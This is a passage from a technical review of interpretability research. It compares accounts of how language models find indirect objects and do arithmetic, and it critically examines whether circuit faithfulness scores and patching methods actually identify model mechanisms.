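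The circuit also explains only part of what people would call doing the task. It accounts for "Mary" scoring higher than "John", but the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a stricter test, requiring the model to write the right name as its next word. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Perhaps "gave the keys to" often continues with a word such as "the", in which case the name movers could be working as described even when the model gets the answer wrong.

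Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also found an internal feature, labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, that was active on almost all the failed "keys" prompts. Removing it didn't help, and accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature detected the word "keys" but didn't cause the failure. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines more broadly whether circuits explain a model's errors, again using the IOI heads as its reference.

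Researchers now also use the list of heads to judge new methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that describes IOI as the most replicated task in circuit discovery, tests six search algorithms by how many of the known heads they find. Its reference list includes the backup name movers but omits the negative name movers. An algorithm can therefore score lower for missing backup heads, which do little in the intact model, and get no credit for finding the negative name mover 10.7, the head whose general role researchers understand best.

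## Arithmetic in language models: one algorithm or many rules of thumb?

Researchers disagree about what algorithm language models use for arithmetic, or whether there is one, whereas the debate over indirect object identification is mostly about how well one proposed algorithm fits one circuit. Several groups have studied how language models complete prompts such as "36+59=", sometimes in the same models, and they describe the computation in very different terms.

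### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic arithmetic operations in four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. This model has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it produces the whole answer to "226 − 68 =" in one step. They used only prompts the model answers correctly, and replaced each component's activation with its activation on another random prompt, such as "21 + 17 =".

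The resulting circuit has only 20 attention heads for multiplication and six for each of the other operations. The most general of these heads each copy one number or the operator to the final position, the "=" sign. MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. When Nikankin and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, its faithfulness averaged 0.96. This score is based on the right answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit.

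Within these MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each of these neurons' activations for every pair of input numbers and found that many follow a simple rule, which they call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, when it has a certain digit in one place, or when one of the input numbers falls within a range.

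A program then matched neurons to rules. If a rule covered 1,000 prompts, for example, the program took the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron was strongest and accepted the match if the rule covered at least 60% of them. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The long list of candidate rules included overlapping ranges of several lengths and remainders for eleven different divisors, so a match is weaker evidence about a neuron than it would be with a short list.

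No single rule determines the answer, so the model has to combine the neurons' effects. The table works through 226 − 68 with five rules. The first belongs to the neuron in layer 24, and the others are invented examples of the same kinds of rule. For simplicity, each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that satisfies it.

| Rule about the result | 158 | 157 | 148 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
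| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Every rule also supports wrong answers, but 158 wins because it is the only number that satisfies all five.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by removing all the neurons for one heuristic. Accuracy on the prompts it applies to fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell by less. A partial drop is expected if the heuristics vote, since the other rules still support the right answer. They also removed neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a given prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. This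 was true from the earliest stage of training at which the model could do arithmetic, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the model neither memorises answers nor uses a general algorithm. One reason is that a proper algorithm would work on every prompt, while Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. But the heuristics only weakly explain these errors. Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons than those it got right, and the neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong.

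### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models store numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the activations for successive numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and they also change steadily as the numbers grow. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number a as

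helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. They included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, like the clock algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, the model adds 6/10 of a turn to 9/10. The total, 15/10, is the same position as 5/10, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 95/100 of a turn. 95 and 195 share that position, and the straight part of the helix distinguishes them.

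To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with its first number changed, then patched in the activation from the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Patching in the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility.

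Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the helices through GPT-J. Attention heads copy them to the final position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into logits. The model still completed 80% of the prompts when they mean-ablated 99% of neurons. They then replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with formulas built from a, b and a + b, using the helix's four periods and a linear term. The model performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs.

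This is good evidence for the helix, but much weaker evidence for rotation. If GPT-J stores numbers as helices, it would presumably store 95 that way however it worked out the answer, so finding the helix for 95 at the final position doesn't show that the model found it by adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and that the clock may be one of several methods the model uses. The helix was also less successful on other tasks. An ordinary statistical summary of the activations worked better for integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

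### A rough size and a last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, adds 36 and 59. They used an attribution graph, which maps how internal features influence one another on a single prompt, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other applies what amounts to a stored addition table to the last digits alone, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

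When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph contains no step that carries a 1, so the model's own description is poor evidence of its method.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that looks nothing like a sum. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer was 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is unusually strong evidence for one step of the computation, because the intervention changed the answer to a specific number predicted in advance, in a new context. It doesn't show that the two paths account for all of the model's addition. The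 features come from a simplified substitute for the model with a reconstruction error of about 22%, so other parts of the model may also contribute.

### Digit by digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that models have a separate circuit for each digit of the answer. ("Modular" here means made of modules and doesn't refer to remainders.) Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, had already found separate streams for each digit in a one-layer transformer trained only to add. Separate circuits for each digit are more surprising in a model such as Llama 3, which reads and writes 578 as one token.

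Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations depend on the two digits in one column, such as 7 and 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. They then swapped these neurons' activations between sums. For example, they gave the model 347 + 231 (= 578) but took the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 (= 773). The model answered 573, changing only the last digit. The table shows how often swaps on addition prompts changed the model's answer in exactly the intended way.

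| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These swaps were less precise than the example suggests. When the researchers swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and the answer with both the units and tens digits changed gained 11. About 30 points went to answers that can't be made by combining digits from the two sums. The circuits are also large, with about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of the digit circuits, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

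The main experiments used only sums without a carry, so no column depended on another. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues took the units neurons' activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and inserted them into 347 + 231. The model's probability shifted mainly towards 572, and much less towards 582, which would include the carry. The units neurons therefore supply the last digit but not the carry. A complete account of addition would also have to explain how the model gets the tens digit right.

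Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics found earlier may be fragments of these circuits. In a small set of neurons they inspected by eye, one that responds to even results belonged to the units circuit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. This explanation makes sense for heuristics that depend on one digit, but it can't cover all of them, because Nikankin's team also found a neuron that responds when the result is divisible by 8, which depends on all three digits.

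### One computation at several levels?

The four accounts overlap. All of them include the fact that the answer to 36 + 59 ends in 5, whether as a heuristic neuron's rule, a position on the circle with period 10, the output of an addition table or the work of a units circuit. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula, a neuron that depends mainly on a + b with period 10 will respond most to sums with a particular last digit, and Nikankin's program would label it as a rule for that digit. Anthropic's researchers also saw their two paths as precise and rough versions of the helix method, although some features, such as one for sums that start with 95, don't fit its periods.

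The accounts conflict over how the model works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Rotation uses one formula for every pair of digits, while an addition table has a separate entry for each pair. A heuristic label such as "last digit is 5" doesn't distinguish the two, because it describes when a neuron responds, not how earlier layers produced that response. One test would be to remove whatever represents 6 + 9. If the model uses a table, it should then fail on 46 + 19 but still manage 47 + 18, though both equal 65, whereas rotation gives no reason to expect this difference.

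The two-path account would also explain the result with carries. If the tens digit comes from a rough estimate of the whole sum, the model doesn't need to carry from one column to the next, and changing the units neurons should not change the tens digit. But the evidence for the two paths comes from Claude and the carry experiment from Llama 3, so this explanation is only a guess about either model.

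Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of prompts. Nikankin's team and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J. On bare prompts with numbers up to 300, GPT-J got 23% of additions right. With numbers below 100 and some added instructions, it got 80.5% right. Both teams looked for the mechanism using only prompts the model had answered correctly, so they studied quite different samples of its behaviour. If GPT-J has more than one method, each team may have found the one the model tends to use on that team's prompts.

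### The same sums in words and code

If the heuristics belong to a general method for arithmetic, they should also appear when the same problem is written differently. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems. The format strongly affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words.

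The researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. For addition and subtraction, circuits of 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance when the researchers ablated the other late-layer neurons. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so this test covers only the last part of the computation. Removing the shared neurons reduced performance far more than removing the same number at random.

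Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. They infer that the model uses the same circuit in every format and fails when the circuit is in the wrong state.

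The experiment does not fully support the inference, because late neurons in a successful run may already carry the answer, and copying them into a failed run could supply it. The result does show that these neurons can deliver an answer in either format. But the failed run might have gone wrong much earlier, for example by misreading the word problem, or have used different components up to that point.

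The evidence that the same neurons matter for arithmetic in symbols, words and code is stronger than the evidence that they do the same thing in each format. When Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B with Nikankin's method, only 30.6% on average had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the labels in any two formats.

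### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

The dispute over heuristics extends beyond sums. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families which of two quantities is larger. A person might convert both quantities to metres and compare them. Alternatively, the model could compare the numbers and the units separately, then combine the results. On a logarithmic scale, the second method gives

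(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The 0.01 is there because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. The total is negative, so 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when this total was far from zero and much worse when it was close.

Sasaki and colleagues used different sets of variables to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table gives the share of the variation in this preference that each set explained on new examples, for metric lengths in the smallest Qwen3 model. "Close comparisons" are those where the total is between −0.2 and 0.2.

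| Variables | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exact differences in number and unit | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The crudest variables predict best, which suggests that the model relies on rough cues. In the example, the larger number favours 110 cm and the larger unit favours 1.2 m, and the model has little else to help it choose between them.

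Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to look for these variables inside the models. They took the number difference from one prompt and the unit difference from another, inserted both into a third, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. This worked better than the same test with the two quantities on a common scale. However, the predictions used the exact differences, which always give the right answer when added. The interventions therefore support the claim that the models compare numbers and units separately, but the evidence that they do so crudely comes from the regressions. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism or completely rule out alternatives.

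### What the word "algorithm" must exclude

Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if relying on it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. This definition is clear, but it applies to parts of a method, not the whole method. Adding the units column is a heuristic in this sense because it doesn't give the full sum, but it is also a step in the algorithm children learn at school. Finding that each neuron follows a partial rule therefore doesn't show that the neurons together lack an algorithm.

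Adding up votes from many rules doesn't distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm either, since the small networks that learned modular addition also add up scores from several frequencies. Errors don't rule out an algorithm, because a network could carry out a general method imprecisely. Anyone could write Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics as a program that checks thousands of conditions, adds up the votes and outputs the winner, so it is an algorithm if any definite procedure counts as one.

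Their denial makes sense if "algorithm" means a method that treats all inputs the same way. In the modular addition networks, one formula gives a neuron's response to every pair of numbers once its frequency and a few constants are known. In the bag of heuristics, researchers have to look at each neuron's activations to find its rule. The description is accurate for many neurons, but it predicts little about a neuron nobody has examined.

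A claim that a model uses a particular algorithm is informative to the extent that it rules out results researchers could otherwise have found. The claim that Claude uses an addition table passed such a test when the predicted year changed to 1998, since almost any other year would have counted against it. The claim about digit circuits passed only in part, because a swap in the units column sometimes changed the tens as well. Researchers have not yet run a comparable test on the central step of the rotation account. The evidence supports the bag of heuristics well as a description of what the neurons respond to, but it can't rule out that the model produces those responses by a general method.

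## Does a high faithfulness score show that the mechanism was found?

High faithfulness scores could not establish whether language models add by rules of thumb or by rotation. Several groups have tested whether such scores can at least show that researchers have found the right components.

### The score depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller and two colleagues list six choices involved in every faithfulness measurement: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or single edges, what to substitute for the ablated values, which token positions to include, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

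Miller's team then rescored the IOI circuit in GPT-2, whose faithfulness Wang and colleagues had measured at 87% by mean-ablating whole heads. The circuit scored substantially higher when Miller's team ablated edges instead. When they ablated edges at specific token positions, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, the median score was well over 100%. Resampling tended to give lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position also lowered them. Scores rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

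The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Similarly, the IOI circuit's scores on single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

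Miller's team found a clearer case in a model built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer. The program outputs the proportion of x's so far in a sequence. One attention head reads the input only to learn each token's position. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling the edge from the input to this head changes nothing, and a circuit defined by resampling leaves the edge out. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so a circuit defined by zero ablation includes the edge. Conmy and colleagues had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one, and three search methods based on resampling had seemed to miss part of it. Miller's team adapted two of these methods to work on single edges, and all three then recovered the resampling circuit perfectly.

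Miller's team concludes that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher also specifies the ablation. On IOI prompts, the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all if the researcher uses zero ablation, but only the part that chooses between the names if they use mean ablation. Some disagreements between scores are therefore harmless, since the researchers were asking different questions. A score far above 100% is more worrying because the ablation itself may be supplying part of the answer, as it did on IOI prompts that repeat both names.

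### Statistical tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the single faithfulness score with statistical tests, three of which are strict.

The equivalence test requires that the circuit and the full model be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit must beat the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. In the independence test, they ablate the circuit and check whether the performance of the rest of the model is still statistically related to that of the intact model, for example because both do better on the same prompts. If it is, the circuit has left out something relevant. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. To decide how small an effect is negligible, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing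 an added edge. Each original edge should have a larger effect when removed than 90% of these added edges do.

They applied the tests to two Tracr programs and four circuits from trained models. The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

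| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test fails a circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt, but passes one whose logit difference is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't reveal a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests would miss one.

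Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so their scores are not due to chance. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without making either less faithful.

The other lenient test checks whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random set of edges of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Oddly, for IOI and greater-than, ablating the circuit by resampling took the output further from the model's normal output than ablating the entire model did. This is probably because resampling everything amounts to an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt,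 whereas resampling only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts in a way that never happens when the model runs normally. The effect disappeared under zero ablation.

These results support the localisation claim, since the published circuits do far better than chance. But they also suggest that the GPT-2 circuits leave out parts the model uses for the task, include parts it doesn't use, or both.

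### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and most automated searches try to maximise it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it picks the better of two circuits of equal size. Matching the sizes matters because a larger circuit could win simply by keeping more of the model. They gave each circuit two scores, both of which are better when higher:

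F = −(average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's), on 100 validation prompts
Q = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model, on 100 other prompts

To score well on Q, a circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its right answers. The greater-than task is an exception, because there Q is the share of predicted years later than the starting year. Geng and colleagues computed F under resampling, mean and zero ablation in turn, but always measured Q under resampling ablation. They use "misranking" for cases where F ranks the circuit with the lower Q above the other.

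Their first experiment used published circuits for IOI, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms rather than a search method. They made hundreds of variants by replacing between one edge and 75% of the edges with random edges from outside the circuit. For acronyms, they replaced whole heads. The table gives the share of pairs of variants that F misranked.

| Task | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
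|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the greater-than task with zero ablation, the circuit with the higher F also had the higher Q in slightly less than half of the pairs. When it had the lower Q instead, the difference averaged 25.5 points.

In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues ran each of four search methods with 30 random seeds per task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges. They compared only circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The figures in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, among the misranked pairs.

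| Method | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the formula for F didn't help. Over all four methods under resampling, F misranked 18.0% of pairs when it used KL divergence, 16.4% when it used the logit difference and 17.6% when it used a difference in probabilities.

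The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% under resampling are less serious than they sound. The misranked circuits differed by only one or two points, and on most of these tasks Q is calculated from 300 answers per circuit, so one point is three answers and some of the reversals may be noise. F and Q also measure different things, because any shift in probability changes F, while Q changes only when the top answer does. The large losses under zero ablation are harder to dismiss.

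Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model to isolate a circuit also changes the inputs that the circuit's own components receive. Suppose a circuit component outputs max(0, s + c − 4), where s comes from inside the circuit and c from outside. In the intact model, s is 2 and c is 3, so the output is 1. Zero ablation sets c to 0, and the output drops to 0 even though the component's weights and its input from the circuit are unchanged. Resampling takes c from another prompt, where it may also be about 3, in which case the component works normally. Under zero ablation, another circuit that doesn't need c can score higher while reproducing less of what the model does.

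To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that differed in Q by at least 0.5 points and that F misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the ablated connections to the values they have in the intact model and recomputed F for both circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, and counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on the held-out prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that F had misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

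The experiment is good evidence that the replaced inputs contribute to the errors, but weaker evidence that they are the whole cause, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close ranking. It would also help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues note that the restored signals may carry information the circuit could not compute alone, so they don't propose restoration as a better score.

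Q has a similar weakness, because it is also measured under ablation. When F under zero ablation disagrees with Q under resampling, that alone doesn't show which ablation is right. Geng and colleagues defend Q by pointing out that the published IOI circuit scores 99%, and that Q generally falls as they replace more of a published circuit. But the published docstring circuit scores only 34%, so either it is a poor account of that model or resampling disrupts the model too. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism behind them, so even a perfect Q wouldn't show that the circuit is the algorithm the model uses.

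### Faithful circuits without the known heads

If two quite different circuits score well on the same behaviour, at most one of them can be the whole mechanism. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report a possible case in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they tested their toolkit, CircuitKIT, on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ran six search methods and scored each circuit twice, once replacing the activations outside it with corrupted ones and once replacing them with zeros. They also counted how many of 15 known IOI heads were among each method's 15 top-ranked components.

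| Method | Score with corrupted activations | Score with zeros | Known heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forward through the model. It did about as well as the best methods, yet none of its top 15 components was a known head. Twelve of the 15 were MLP blocks.

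This shows that a high faithfulness score tells us little about which components a method ranks as most important. It doesn't prove that GPT-2 has a second IOI mechanism. The circuits that Seth and colleagues scored were considerably larger than 15 components, so CD-T's may include known heads from further down its ranking. GPT-2 also relies on its MLP blocks for the task, so CD-T's selections are not necessarily wrong. The experiment used one random seed.

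The two scores can also conflict for a single circuit. Seth and colleagues looked for the components that make a small Qwen model refuse harmful requests. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When they replaced them with zeros, the score was −2.61, which means that the isolated circuit's output on harmful requests was further towards compliance than the full model's output on harmless ones. Reporting only one of these scores would misrepresent the circuit.

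A high score also did not show which components could be deleted without harming the model. Seth and colleagues ranked the components of a Llama model in ten ways and, for each ranking, deleted the lowest 30%. Rankings that produced more faithful circuits tended to leave the model less accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between faithfulness and accuracy. They caution that this figure comes from one model and one task.

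### Comparison with a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of places in the brain it tested, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that researchers should check whether their method also finds an explanation in a network with random weights.

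They propose running the method on the trained network and on a number of randomised copies, then computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations. They trained probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in randomised copies of BERT. A random layer still passes on information about which words a review contains, and a probe can presumably learn which of those words indicate a positive review. In a second test, on parts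 of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies, so the control rules out many findings but not all.

They did not run the test on circuits, but cite earlier work as evidence there, including Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps and the exhaustive search through tiny networks. They say that search found several incompatible explanations even in random networks. The control would work for a circuit search as it does for an alignment map. If the search finds equally faithful circuits in an untrained model, high faithfulness in the trained model is little evidence that it found the mechanism.

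Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. If a trained model has two pathways that can each do the task alone, a circuit for either one could easily beat the random networks, so the control gives no reason to prefer one. They trace most false findings to this problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability because the data don't identify a single explanation. They recommend stating which explanations are under consideration and reporting how uncertain the choice between them is.

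### Patching along a direction

Distributed alignment search and related methods patch a direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output exactly as a researcher predicts, even when the model does not normally use that direction.

A layer with two coordinates illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, so it distinguishes the prompts, but no later component uses it. The second coordinate is 0 on both prompts, but later components would change the answer if it were 1. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The layer does not affect which answer the model gives to A or B.

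To patch from A into B along a direction v of length 1, a researcher computes

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) · v

where p_A and p_B are the lengths of the two activations along v. For the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, p_A is 1/√2 and p_B is −1/√2. Their difference is √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1).

| What the researcher patches from A into B | Resulting activation | Does the answer change? |
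|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | no |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | no |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | no |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | yes |

Because the two prompts differ in the first coordinate, the diagonal patch moves the second coordinate to a value it has on neither prompt. A method that searches for directions with the largest effect on the output tends to find such diagonals.

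This can easily happen in MLP blocks. They typically have four times as many hidden neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden layer cannot affect the block's output. On IOI, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues' analysis gave that layer a negligible role. Makelov and colleagues argue that the same effect explains why a fact in a language model can be edited by a small change to the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

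They don't reject the method altogether. They also found a direction for the position signal where the known circuit predicts it, and confirmed that direction's role with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem than the hidden layers of MLP blocks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov's team would accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

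The two-coordinate layer shows why the definition is hard to settle. The layer can also be described using two diagonal directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both carry the difference between the prompts and could change the answer, but their effects cancel. On this description, the patch separated two real signals rather than creating one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are equivalent, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain a perfectly cancelling pair. Their judgement is reasonable, but the patching result alone can't confirm it. Patching the whole layer is a useful check, because an effect that appears along one direction and vanishes for the full layer needs an explanation on either view. The check isn't conclusive, since another signal in the same layer could mask a real one.

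### What benchmarks can settle

We can test whether a faithfulness score tracks the mechanism by using models whose mechanism is already known. InterpBench provides small, partly synthetic transformers with specified circuits, and Geng and colleagues also ran their experiments on ten of them. Even with these models, they first had to decide what counted as the circuit. One model's specification listed 30 edges, but it took 587 edges to reproduce the computation as the benchmark runs it, because the benchmark keeps every outgoing connection of a component. The edge-level and source-level versions of a circuit differ in the same way.

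InterpBench can expose a bad method. On one task, the circuits that EAP found agreed with the model on only 26% of answers on average, while EAP-IG's agreed on 100%. InterpBench also gives direct evidence that matching the model's answers isn't enough to show that a circuit is the true mechanism. In nine of the ten models, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the known circuit of the same size, and in the tenth they tied at 100%. A researcher who chose the circuit that agreed most with the model would have passed over the true mechanism in most of these cases, though the gap was usually less than two points.

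A faithfulness score that works on InterpBench's synthetic models may not work as well on ordinary language models. For circuits from the search methods, F misranked 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench models under resampling and 18.0% in models that learned their task through ordinary training. The tasks and the sets of circuits also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

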